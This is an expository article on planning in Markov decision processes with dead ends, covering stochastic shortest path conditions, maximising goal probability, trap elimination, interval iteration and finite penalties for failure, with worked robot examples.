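# Markov decision processes with dead ends: planning when the goal can become unreachable

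## Goals, policies and dead ends

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then incurs a cost (or receives a reward) and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The model comes from operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it for problems as different as managing inventory and controlling Mars rovers.

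Many of these problems have a goal, such as getting a rover to a certain rock or a traveller to a concert. For decades, the standard theory assumed that an agent that acts well is certain to reach its goal eventually. This is often not true of real missions. The rover may break down on the way, and then no plan can get it to the rock. A state from which the goal cannot be reached is called a dead end. If every plan risks a dead end, the usual aim of minimizing expected cost no longer separates good plans from bad ones.

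### States, actions and policies

A goal-oriented MDP, as formulated in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012), has finite sets of states and actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a moves the agent from state s to state s′, and a cost function C(s, a) gives the cost of taking action a in state s. Some states are goals. Goals are absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there, and it incurs no further cost. There is usually also a known start state, s₀.

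Because the process is Markov, whoever writes the model has to include in the state anything from the past that affects the future. If the battery matters, "in the hall with 40% charge" and "in the hall with 3% charge" are two different states.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It is stationary if the choice depends on the current state alone, and not on the time or on how the agent got there. Two numbers describe how well a policy π does from a state s. One is its expected cost,

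J^π(s) = E[ C(S₀, A₀) + C(S₁, A₁) + C(S₂, A₂) + … ],

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and the run begins in S₀ = s. The sum has no discount factor, so a cost a thousand steps away counts in full. The other number is the success probability P^π(s), the probability that the agent ever reaches a goal. The highest success probability that any policy achieves from s is P*(s).

Policies can rank differently by expected cost and by success probability. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives a simple case in which one action leads straight to the goal and another leads there through a chain of k intermediate states. Both reach the goal with probability 1, but if each step costs 1, their expected costs are 1 and k + 1.

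A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1, and improper otherwise. A proper policy need not reach the goal within any fixed number of steps. For example, if a robot's goal is to open a jammed door and each push has a 1/2 chance of opening it, pushing until the door opens is a proper policy, even though no fixed number of pushes is guaranteed to be enough.

### The stochastic shortest path problem

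In 1991 Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, set out the conditions under which minimising expected cost works as an objective. The problem was older. Eaton and Zadeh had studied it in 1962 as a problem of pursuit, in which a pursuer must intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time, and they had already introduced the notion of a proper policy. Later authors wrote of "first passage" and "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis admitted to feeling "only slightly guilty" about adding a fourth name, and theirs is the one that stuck. A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is a goal-oriented MDP that meets two conditions:

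1. At least one stationary policy is proper, whatever state the agent begins in.
2. Every improper stationary policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

Condition 2 is needed because an agent that only minimises cost could otherwise achieve a lower total by never reaching the goal. *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kolobov, 2013) describes a narrower definition that is easier to check: every action outside the goal has a strictly positive cost. This guarantees Condition 2, because an improper policy has some chance of running for ever and so accumulating infinite cost. The 1991 definition is more general, since it also allows zero and negative costs.

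In an SSP the lowest achievable expected cost, J*, satisfies the Bellman equation. For every state s that is not a goal,

J(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and J is 0 at the goals. In words, the cost of a state is the price of its best action plus the average cost of wherever that action leads.

Take the robot at the jammed door, and suppose its goal lies just behind it. A push costs 1 and opens the door with probability 0.5; otherwise the robot stays where it is. It can also go round the building, which costs 3 and always works. The Bellman equation for the one state outside the door is

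J = min{ 1 + 0.5 J, 3 }.

The solution is J = 2. Pushing then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is lower than the cost of the detour, so the robot should push until the door opens.

Value iteration, which goes back to Richard Bellman in 1957, solves such equations when there are too many states to do it by hand. It starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. Each replacement is called a Bellman backup. In the door example, a guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. A guess of 10 becomes 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and also approaches 2. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that, under their two conditions and with finitely many actions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any initial guess, and some optimal policy is both stationary and proper. To get an optimal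 policy, the agent takes an action that attains the minimum in each state.

Small changes to the door example show what each condition does. Suppose first that the robot may also wait outside for free. The equation becomes J = min{ J, 1 + 0.5 J, 3 }, and every number up to 2 solves it. Value iteration started at 0 stays there. The lowest possible cost is in fact 0, since waiting for ever is free, but a robot that does so never gets in. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyse the same failure in a problem with a single state, where staying costs a and leaving for the goal costs b. If a is positive, b is the only solution. If a is 0 and b is positive, every number up to b is a solution, and staying for ever is the policy with the lowest cost.

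Now suppose instead that the door is welded shut and the way round is blocked, and that each step the robot stands there has a cost of 1. The equation becomes J = 1 + J, which has no finite solution, and value iteration produces 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without converging. The state outside the door is now a dead end, so no proper policy exists.

Both conditions are still standard. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) assumes them for robot motion planning. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) relies on them and on the 1991 theorem for some of its results.

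### Dead ends, avoidable and unavoidable

A dead end is a state where P* is 0, meaning that no policy can reach the goal from it. A state is not a dead end just because the agent's current policy has no chance of reaching the goal, since a better policy might reach it with certainty. A state where the best policy succeeds one time in a hundred is not a dead end either.

An agent can also keep moving after it reaches a dead end. A robot locked into the wrong wing of a building can roam its rooms indefinitely, passing through many states that are all dead ends. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends* that the model's description marks the goals but not the dead ends, so a planner has to work out which states those are. The next section covers how to do this.

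If dead ends exist but P*(s₀) is 1, they are avoidable. For example, a robot in a building with an open stairwell may steer well enough never to go near it. This is not strictly an SSP, because the goal cannot be reached from the bottom of the stairwell, but minimizing expected cost still works. With positive costs, any policy that risks the stairwell has infinite expected cost from the start, while some policy that is proper from the start has finite expected cost, so the minimum-cost policy is safe. However, plain value iteration never converges, because its estimates for the dead ends keep growing. Leaving out states that the robot cannot reach from the start does not fix this, as Kolobov and colleagues note, since a bad choice can still lead from the start into a dead end.

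If P*(s₀) is below 1, dead ends are unavoidable, and every policy that pursues the goal risks ending in one. A robot that never leaves its charging dock may avoid dead ends, but it also never reaches the goal. Chang and Bansal give a small example. From the start, one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and each otherwise leads to a dead end. No proper policy exists, so the problem is not an SSP. We can still compare the actions by their probability of reaching the goal, and the second is better, so P*(s₀) = 3/4.

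A goal often becomes unreachable because the agent does something it cannot undo. Kolobov mentions a robot that falls off an elevation, but many smaller acts, such as letting a door lock behind oneself, are also irreversible. Resources can also run out. A delivery drone that is three kilometres from its customer, with enough charge to fly two and no charger in range, is in a dead end even though nothing is broken and it made no single fatal move.

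Deadlines can also make a goal unreachable. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, a music fan remembers a concert in another city only on the day it takes place. A regular flight with a layover is cheap, but the fan will miss the concert if they miss the connection. Sometimes the cause is bad luck, as when a rover's chassis fails before it reaches the site of its experiment. Sometimes the goal is impossible from the start. If a courier robot has a parcel for a room that builders have since walled up, P*(s₀) = 0, and the robot can only save the cost of trying.

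The causes overlap. For example, an aircraft's crash in a storm can result from both the pilot's choice to fly into it and chance. The cause makes no difference to the mathematics, since P* is 0 in every case, but it does matter for the state description. A model of the concert trip that leaves out the time treats the airport before and after the last departure as the same state, so it will still give a positive probability of success after the last departure.

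### Dead ends and failure states

Whether a state is a dead end depends only on the transition probabilities and the goal, so a dead end need not be harmful, although people tend to associate the term with disaster. A failure state is one that the designer has marked as a state the agent must not enter, based on somebody's judgement about harm.

The literature on formal verification, which checks systems against precise requirements, distinguishes failure states from dead ends. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety requirement as a bound on the probability of never visiting a set B of bad states, and a reachability requirement as a bound on the probability of eventually visiting a set G of target states. Its example is a drone that flies past trees to a target while the wind pushes it about. A drone wrecked by hitting a tree has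 entered both a failure state and a dead end, and cases like this probably explain why the two are easily confused.

Dead ends and harm can occur separately. A mail robot with a letter due that day is in a dead end if it finds the office locked for the night, but the only harm is a late letter. Another robot crosses a living room, knocks over a vase and reaches the kitchen on time. Its probability of success is 1 both before and after the vase falls. If the route past the vase has the lowest cost, a planner that minimises cost will choose it, and a planner that avoids every dead end would also allow it.

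A planner that avoids dead ends therefore protects only what its goal includes. A designer can widen that protection by changing the goal. If the goal becomes "reach the kitchen with the vase whole", every state with a broken vase becomes a dead end, and the same algorithm avoids breaking it. The designer can also make each failure state absorbing, so that a run that enters one can never go on to the goal, as Grover and colleagues do for their bad states. Either change works only for harms that the designer thought of.

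A state is unsafe if no policy starting from it can guarantee that failure states are avoided. For example, a robot sliding down a wet floor towards the vase has broken nothing yet, but it may have no action left that is sure to stop it. Even a 1% risk of failure under the best policy makes a state unsafe, whereas a state is a dead end only if no policy has any chance of success.

### Three routes with infinite cost

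From here on, we compare objectives using one small example. A robot must reach a room by the stairs, a corridor or a ramp. It chooses a route once, at the start, and incurs the cost of the attempt whether or not it succeeds. If the attempt fails, the robot is stuck in a dead end, where it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever.

| Route | Cost of the attempt | Success probability | Probability of the dead end |
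|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Corridor | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ramp | 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

P* at the start is 0.99, which the ramp achieves, so the dead end is unavoidable. The expected costs are easy to write down:

- Stairs: 1 + 0.10 × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = ∞
- Corridor: 4 + 0.02 × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = ∞
- Ramp: 20 + 0.01 × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = ∞

The Bellman equation doesn't distinguish between the routes either. At the dead end it becomes J = 1 + J, so the cost there is infinite, and at the start it takes the minimum of three infinite costs. Every route attains that minimum, as does any policy that picks a route at random. A fourth route that failed 99 times in 100 would attain it too. Kolobov and colleagues trace the problem to an unstated assumption in minimising expected cost, which is that some policy has a finite expected cost. When dead ends are unavoidable, there may be no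 such policy.

Comparing expected totals after a fixed number of steps doesn't settle which policy is best, because the ranking depends on the cutoff and the SSP objective provides no basis for choosing one. After 10 steps in the dead end, the expected totals are 2 for the stairs, 4.2 for the corridor and 20.1 for the ramp, so the stairs look best. After 10,000 steps, the totals are 1,001, 204 and 120, and the order is reversed.

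Making the dead end free does not help either. The expected costs become finite, at 1, 4 and 20, but failure now adds nothing to them. The stairs therefore rank first however risky they are, and a trapdoor that costs 0.5 and drops the robot straight into the dead end would rank above all three routes. Kolobov notes more generally that a policy that never reaches the goal can be more profitable than one that does. To rank the three routes sensibly, an objective must either assign failure a finite penalty or prioritize the chance of success over cost.

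## Finding out where the goal can still be reached

Before comparing policies, a planner needs to know from which states it can still reach the goal, and with what probability. If the model is known and small enough to list, this takes three steps. A backward search finds the dead ends, a repeated version of that search finds the states from which some policy is certain to succeed, and a numerical calculation then gives P* for the remaining states. The searches are quick and exact, but the calculation can give badly wrong results, as it did for years in widely used software.

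A courier robot that has to reach a mail room, the goal, will serve as the example. Besides the goal, its model has five states:

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | lift | hall 0.5, ledge 0.5 |
| Start | hatch | door 0.6, cellar 0.4 |
| Hall | walk | door 1 |
| Hall | shortcut | goal 0.9, cellar 0.1 |
| Door | push | goal 0.5, door 0.5 |
| Ledge | wait | ledge 1 |
| Ledge | try | goal 0.3, cellar 0.7 |
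| Cellar | roam | cellar 1 |

### Searching backwards for dead ends

A state is a dead end if no chain of possible outcomes leads from it to the goal. To find the dead ends, the planner marks the goal, then repeatedly marks every state with an action that may lead to a marked state, until a pass marks no new states. The states still unmarked are dead ends.

In the example, the first pass marks the door (through "push"), the hall (through "shortcut") and the ledge (through "try"). The second pass marks the start, because the lift may stop at the hall. Nothing leads out of the cellar, so it is the only dead end.

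The search uses only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so its result is affected by errors in the list of outcomes but not by errors in their estimated probabilities. If the modeller overlooked a ladder out of the cellar, for example, the search would wrongly label the cellar a dead end.

### Finding the states where success can be certain

For P* to be 1, it is not enough that a path to the goal exists. The agent must also be able to avoid every outcome after which success is no longer certain. The planner starts with a candidate set that contains every state except the dead ends, and repeats two operations:

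1. Delete every action that has any chance of leading out of the candidate set.
2. Search backwards from the goal again, using only the remaining actions, and drop every state that the search does not find.

When a round drops no state, the states that remain are exactly those with P* = 1.

In the first round, the planner deletes "hatch", "shortcut" and "try", since each may end in the cellar. The search then finds the door, the hall and the start, but not the ledge, where only "wait" is left. The planner therefore removes the ledge, and in the second round it deletes "lift", which may stop there. The start now has no actions, so it is removed too. The third round changes nothing, leaving the hall, the door and the goal.

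The procedure never keeps a state wrongly. From each remaining state, the agent can follow a shortest path to the goal using actions that never leave the set. This gives it at least some fixed chance of arriving within the next few steps. If it doesn't arrive, it is still in the set and can try again, so the probability that it never arrives is zero. The procedure also never drops a state wrongly. If P* = 1 at a state, an optimal policy from there uses only actions whose outcomes all have P* = 1, and the first operation never deletes those actions.

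The ledge shows why the second operation, the backward search, is necessary. "Wait" never leaves the candidate set, but it never reaches the goal either. Without the backward search, the procedure would find the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. That version can be used to find unsafe states when checking a learned policy.

These two tests are standard in formal verification. The developers of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, call them Prob0A (probability 0 under all policies) and Prob1E (probability 1 under at least one).

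These methods need a finite model. If a state has infinitely many actions, which succeed with probabilities 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, the agent can get as close to certainty as it likes, but no action attains it. *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) studies infinite models of systems whose communication channels lose some messages. It proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the success probability can come arbitrarily close to 1. For these models, an algorithm can still decide whether some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1.

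### Calculating the probabilities in between

The start and the ledge are left over, with P* somewhere between 0 and 1. The problem of maximising the success probability while ignoring cost has the name MAXPROB, and P* satisfies a version of the Bellman equation without costs:

- P(s) = 1 if s is a goal,
- P(s) = 0 if s is a dead end,
- P(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P(s′) otherwise.

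With the results of the two searches filled in, the example has two equations:

P(start) = max{ 0.5 + 0.5 P(ledge), 0.6 }

P(ledge) = max{ P(ledge), 0.3 }

Value iteration from 0 solves them in two sweeps. The first gives 0.3 for the ledge and 0.6 for the start, where the hatch looks best because the ledge's value was still 0. The second raises the value of the lift to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and nothing changes after that. So P* at the start is 0.65, dead ends are unavoidable, and the robot should take the lift.

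The alternative is linear programming, which finds the smallest non-negative numbers for which P(s) is at least Σ T(s, a, s′) P(s′) for every action a, with the goals fixed at 1 and the dead ends at 0. In the example, P(ledge) must be at least 0.3 and P(start) at least both 0.6 and 0.5 + 0.5 P(ledge), which again gives 0.3 and 0.65. The method is exact and takes polynomial time, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that it often performs worse than value iteration once a model has more than a few thousand states. Variants of value iteration are the default in PRISM and in Storm, another leading model checker. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still describes value iteration as the method of choice in most tools.

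A policy built from these values may never reach the goal, even if every action attains the optimum in the Bellman equation, which would be enough in an SSP. On the ledge, "try" has the value 0.3, but so does "wait", because it leaves the agent on the ledge, whose value is 0.3. An agent that always chooses "wait" never moves. Building the policy outwards from the goal avoids this, by giving each state a best action that can lead to a state already dealt with. On the ledge, this rules out "wait", which leads only back to the ledge.

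### Why a planner may wait for ever

A worse problem arises if value iteration starts from high values. Write x for the ledge. Its equation is

P(x) = max{ P(x), 0.3 },

and every number from 0.3 to 1 solves it. Mathematicians call such solutions fixed points, because a backup leaves them unchanged. Starting from 0, the first backup gives 0.3, which is correct. Starting from 1, the backup gives 1 again, and so does every later one.

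The value at the start then also stays at 1. The resulting policy takes the lift and, if the lift stops at the ledge, waits there forever. It succeeds with probability 0.5, while even the hatch would succeed with probability 0.6.

Free waiting outside the jammed door caused the same kind of failure. The SSP conditions rule such loops out, but MAXPROB ignores cost, so all its loops are free. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (2011), give the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. The operators want to maximise the probability of a safe shutdown, and the penalty for a failed one is hard to estimate. But in the model they can keep inserting and raising the control rods for ever at no cost.

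P* is always the smallest solution. After n backups from 0, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, and these values rise towards P*. They never exceed another solution, because a backup that starts from lower values never produces higher results.

Loops cause trouble only when they let the agent stay within a group of states with certainty. The door can lead back to itself, but every push has a chance of ending the loop, so its equation, P = 0.5 + 0.5P, has only the solution 1. In verification, a group in which the agent can stay with certainty is called an end component. It consists of a set of states and some of their actions, where these actions never lead out of the set and allow the agent to get from any state in it to any other. The ledge with "wait" and the cellar with "roam" are both end components.

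The difficulty disappears if the model has no loops. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that value iteration then has a single fixed point and reaches it from any starting values. They argue that this case matters in practice. For instance, no state can recur if every action uses up part of a fixed budget, or in their model of a computer network attacker who tries each exploit at most once.

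The two graph searches do not remove the problem in other models, because they fix the value only of states where P* is 0 or 1, and P* at the ledge is neither. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives a similar counterexample, with two states between which the agent can move freely. The true value of both is 0.5, but setting both to 1 also satisfies the equations. The paper points out that a theorem in a reference work on model checking is wrong on this point.

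Starting from 0 avoids the false solutions, but there are two reasons to start from higher values. The first is speed, because search methods that save time by skipping parts of the state space need an admissible heuristic, which for success probabilities means an initial estimate that is never too low. The second is that when values rise from 0, we can't tell from them how much further they have to rise.

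### Permanent and transient traps

Kolobov and colleagues' 2011 method, FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"), starts from high values and still arrives at P*. It alternates between two operations.

In the first step, FRET follows the actions that currently look best from the start state and uses ordinary backups to update the values of the states it meets until they stop changing. In the second step, it fixes errors that backups cannot. It builds the graph of all the currently best actions, including ties, and looks for traps. A trap is a group of non-goal states that can all reach one another in this graph and that no arrow in the graph leaves. If an agent in a trap acts on the current values, it will never reach the goal.

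What happens next depends on whether the agent could leave by an action that currently looks worse:

- A trap is permanent if no action of any kind leads out. All its states are dead ends, and in MAXPROB their value becomes 0.
- A trap is transient if some action may lead out. All its states then get the value of the best such exit.

FRET repeats both operations until no value changes. On the robot's model, with every value initially 1, it goes as follows:

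| Round | Cellar | Ledge | Start | Trap that FRET corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | cellar, permanent |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ledge, transient |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | none |

In the first round, all actions look equally good, so "try" is in the graph and the ledge has a way out. Only the cellar is a trap. Once the cellar's value is 0, "try" is worth 0.3 and "wait" is worth 1, so the ledge becomes a trap. FRET lowers the ledge's value to 0.3, the value of its only exit, and the next backup gives the correct value for the start.

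Lowering the values of the states in a transient trap to that of its best exit never puts them below their true values. Any policy that reaches the goal from inside the trap must leave by some exit, and that exit's current value is at least its true value. All states in the trap can share one value because the agent can move between them with certainty and at no cost. This value may still be too high if FRET has not yet corrected the states beyond the exit, but a later round will then lower it.

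The published FRET algorithm also handles a broader class of problems with rewards and costs. In that class, only policies that reach the goal with certainty count, so a permanent trap gets the value −∞ instead of 0. In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues described a simpler variant for MAXPROB alone. It sweeps the whole state space, alternating backups with the removal of traps, and converges to P* from any starting values.

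### When a small change hides a large error

A planner that starts its values at 0 handles traps correctly, but it has to stop at some point. The usual rule was to stop when a sweep changed the values by less than a small tolerance, which is unsound.

A state might have only one action, which reaches the goal with probability 0.00003, reaches a dead end with probability 0.00001 and otherwise changes nothing. The process eventually ends in one or the other, so P* is 0.00003 / 0.00004 = 0.75. The first backup from 0 raises the estimate by only 0.00003, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops there and returns 0.00003 as the probability of reaching the goal.

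Real software has made errors of this size. Haddad and Monmege built a chain of states in which a run starts in the middle and each step is the toss of a fair coin. The run reaches an end after a set number of consecutive steps in the same direction, and a change of direction returns it to the middle. One end is the goal, so by symmetry the success probability is 1/2. With ten steps to each end and a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten sweeps and gave 0.000977. With the change between sweeps measured relative to the current value, it stopped after 780 sweeps and gave 0.198. In both cases it reported that the calculation had converged. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* describes a test on a 41-state model whose correct answer is 0.5, in which PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

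A stricter tolerance helps, but one cannot know in advance how strict it has to be. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small model in which P* is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a hundred million, they returned 0.7497. A planner could run the theoretical maximum number of sweeps that value iteration can need, but this maximum grows exponentially with the size of the model, and for most models it overestimates the sweeps needed by far too much to be useful.

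### Closing in from both sides

A sound stopping rule also needs an upper bound. If one sequence of values rises towards P* and another falls towards it, P* always lies between them, and the planner can stop when the gap is small enough. Haddad and Monmege call this interval iteration. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) arrived at the same idea independently in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*.

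The lower values start at 0 and the upper values at 1, except that goal states always have value 1 and dead ends always have value 0. Each sweep applies the same backup to both. After n sweeps, the lower value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, and the upper value is the highest probability of avoiding dead ends for n steps.

This fails when there are end components, because an agent that stays in one never enters a dead end. On the ledge, the upper value remains at 1. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with two states, each with an action that leads to the other. P* is 0.5 in both, but each state's upper value stays at 1 because the other's does, so the error never falls below 0.5.

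The solution is to collapse every end component into a single state. The planner deletes the actions that always stay inside the component and retains those that may leave it. The new state has value 1 if the component contains a goal, and 0 if it has neither a goal nor an exit. Otherwise it has all the exits of the original states, and P* is unchanged because the agent could always reach any of those exits from anywhere in the component.

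Collapsing removes "wait" from the ledge, so the equation becomes P(x) = 0.3, which has one solution. The lower and upper bounds for the start are 0.6 and 1 after the first sweep, and both are 0.65 after the second.

To use the resulting policy in the original model, the agent has to reach the state that has the chosen exit. It can pick actions inside the component at random until it gets there, which happens with probability 1.

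Finding the end components is a graph problem. The planner deletes the actions that may lead out of the current set of states, splits the set into groups of states that can all reach one another, and repeats both steps on each group until nothing changes. This takes polynomial time. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) speeds it up for models in compressed form by deleting actions while the search for groups is still running.

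After the collapse, every policy ends up in a goal or a dead end with probability 1, and Haddad and Monmege use this to show that the bounds must meet. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of finishing, from any state. That chance is at least η^I, so after n × I sweeps the gap between the bounds is at most

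(1 − η^I)^n.

For their coin-tossing chain, η is 0.5 and I is 10, and the formula guarantees a gap of 0.001 after roughly 70,700 sweeps. Their program needed 10,548 and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Soundness thus requires more sweeps. PRISM had stopped after ten, but its answer was useless. In Quatmann and Katoen's small model, interval iteration took about 300,000 sweeps.

With two bounds, a planner can also answer some questions before computing P* precisely. Steinmetz and colleagues consider a company that asks whether an attacker can break into its customer database with probability above 0.01. The planner can stop with "yes" once the lower bound exceeds 0.01, or with "no" once the upper bound falls below it.

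Haddad and Monmege first collapse the end components, which requires the whole model. Brázdil and colleagues simulate runs from the start state, always choosing an action with the highest upper bound, and update both bounds as they go. If a run goes on for long, they check the states it has visited for end components and collapse any they find. On four standard test models, this method needed about a thousandth of the states on average. FRET also explores only part of the model, but it keeps only one of the two bounds.

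### Faster bounds and more reliable programs

Quatmann and Katoen found a way to get both bounds without starting one sequence at 1. For the simplest case, a model with one action per state, they calculate two numbers for each state after k steps: the probability r that the run has reached the goal, and the probability u that it is still undecided. They then calculate r / (1 − u) for every undecided state, which is the share of successes among the runs that have finished. The smallest and the largest of these shares bound the success probability of the runs that have not. For the starting state this gives

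r + u × (smallest share) ≤ P ≤ r + u × (largest share).

For the slow action from earlier, r is 0.00003 and u is 0.99996 after a single step, so the only share is 0.00003 / 0.00004 = 0.75. Both bounds are then 0.00003 + 0.99996 × 0.75 = 0.75, which is exact. On ordinary test models, the average speed-up was only about 20%. The method extends to models with choices, but it still requires collapsing their end components.

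Another approach, optimistic value iteration, updates only the lower bounds until they seem to have settled. It then guesses an upper bound by adding a small amount to each value and applies a backup to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. Brázdil and colleagues (2024) call it quite efficient in practice, but it does not combine with their own method, which needs upper bounds throughout to guide the simulation.

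*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with models whose probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. It makes the upper values converge by discounting them, multiplying them at each step by a factor α slightly below 1. Waiting on the ledge then loses a little value with every sweep, until trying has the higher value. The discounted upper values tend to a limit below the true probability, while the undiscounted lower values rise towards the true probability, so the two must cross, and the program stops when they do. The error can be made as small as the user likes by choosing α close enough to 1.

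Researchers have also extended upper bounds to games, in which a second player influences what happens. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for games in which both players move at the same time and may need to randomise. Collapsing end components does not work in these games, so the algorithm looks for groups of states where play can get stuck and lowers their upper values to the best that a player can achieve by leaving, much as FRET treats a transient trap.

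A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug or rounds numbers carelessly. *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition* presents the first computer-checked proof that an algorithm for finding end components is correct, and a working implementation in an existing model checker. The verified implementation is about as fast as the unverified one.

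Rounding is harder to deal with. Tools that use interval iteration often stop when the relative difference between the bounds is at most one in a thousand or one in a million, according to *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021). The proof that the bounds get this close assumes exact arithmetic, but computers normally round after every operation. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) notes that, with rounding, the bounds may not converge to the same value. If a program always rounds the lower bounds down and the upper bounds up, P* still lies between them, but the gap may stop shrinking before it reaches the tolerance.

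## Putting a finite price on failure

P* measures how reliable a plan can be, but not how much extra reliability is worth. In the three-route example, the ramp fails half as often as the corridor and costs five times as much. A designer can choose between them by assigning a finite penalty D to failure and then minimising expected cost as usual. Kolobov and colleagues formalised this approach in 2012 as fSSPUDE, a class of stochastic shortest path problems with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty. The main difficulty is deciding where the agent should incur the penalty.

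### Charging only in dead ends

The obvious rule, which ends the run with a penalty of D when the agent enters a dead end, requires the planner to find the dead ends first. It can also make a dead end look better than a state from which the goal is still reachable.

Kolobov and colleagues show this with a state s that has only one action. The action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of s is therefore

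J(s) = ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which is more than the D that a dead end costs. If D is 100 and ε is 0.1, for example, the action costs 10.1 and the total is 100.1. A planner that could send the agent either to s or straight into a dead end would pick the dead end.

This is partly reasonable, since a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 gives an expected saving of 10, slightly less than its cost of 10.1. But it is awkward that the agent can avoid this cost only by deliberately entering a dead end.

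A higher penalty does not remove the problem in general. If the action's cost stays at 10.1, raising D to 200 helps, because s then costs 190.1, which is less than D. But for any D the designer picks, some models have a state like s whose action costs slightly too much for that D.

### Letting the agent quit anywhere

The solution is to let the agent quit in any state, dead end or not, by paying D. The Bellman equation becomes

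J(s) = min{ D, min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }.

Now no state can have a cost above D. In the state s above, the agent quits and incurs a cost of 100, exactly as it would in a dead end. The planner also doesn't need a list of dead ends, because in a dead end where each step costs 1, the equation J = min{ D, 1 + J } has only one solution, D.

This makes D the penalty for giving up on the goal. An agent will accept it even where success is still possible if the expected cost of continuing is higher.

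Kolobov and colleagues prove that the new problem is an SSP. They add an action to every state that costs D and leads to a goal with certainty. Both SSP conditions then hold:

1. A proper policy exists, because the agent can quit immediately in every state.
2. If every step has a positive cost, every improper policy still has infinite expected cost. (The paper allows other costs too, but requires that policies which may never reach the goal have infinite cost in the original model.)

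The 1991 theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis therefore applies, and value iteration finds the optimal costs from any starting values. The standard algorithms for SSPs need only one change, a cap of D on each backup. miniGPT, a planning package from 2005, did this before anyone had worked out the theory.

Quitting counts as reaching a goal only for the purposes of the proof. A policy's real success probability is its probability of reaching the goal in the original model, with every quit counted as a failure.

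The cap also has to apply in every state. The paper's formula for the cost of a policy, read literally, applies the cap only once, to the total expected cost from the start. Every route with any risk of a dead end would then cost exactly D, since its uncapped expected cost is infinite. The Bellman equation above avoids this by capping the cost of the dead end before averaging.

Value iteration can still be slow. If it starts from 0 and each step costs 1, the estimate for a dead end rises by 1 per sweep until it reaches D. Until then, the planner underestimates the cost of failure and may choose a route that is too risky. Starting from D avoids this slow rise, but many search methods need initial estimates that never exceed the true cost, so they benefit from recognising dead ends early.

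### The three routes with a penalty

The robot can now quit at the start for D, or try a route and pay D if it ends up stuck. The expected costs are:

- Quit at once: D
- Stairs: 1 + 0.10 D
- Corridor: 4 + 0.02 D
- Ramp: 20 + 0.01 D

The best choice depends on D:

| Penalty D | Best choice | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.11 | Quit at once | 0 |
| About 1.11 to 37.5 | Stairs | 0.90 |
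| 37.5 to 1,600 | Corridor | 0.98 |
| Above 1,600 | Ramp | 0.99 |

Each threshold is the added cost per failure prevented. The corridor costs 3 more per run than the stairs and prevents 8 failures in every 100 runs, or 300 / 8 = 37.5 per failure prevented. The ramp costs 16 more per run than the corridor and prevents one more failure in every 100 runs, or 1,600 per failure prevented. In each comparison, the robot should take the safer route if a failure costs more than the threshold.

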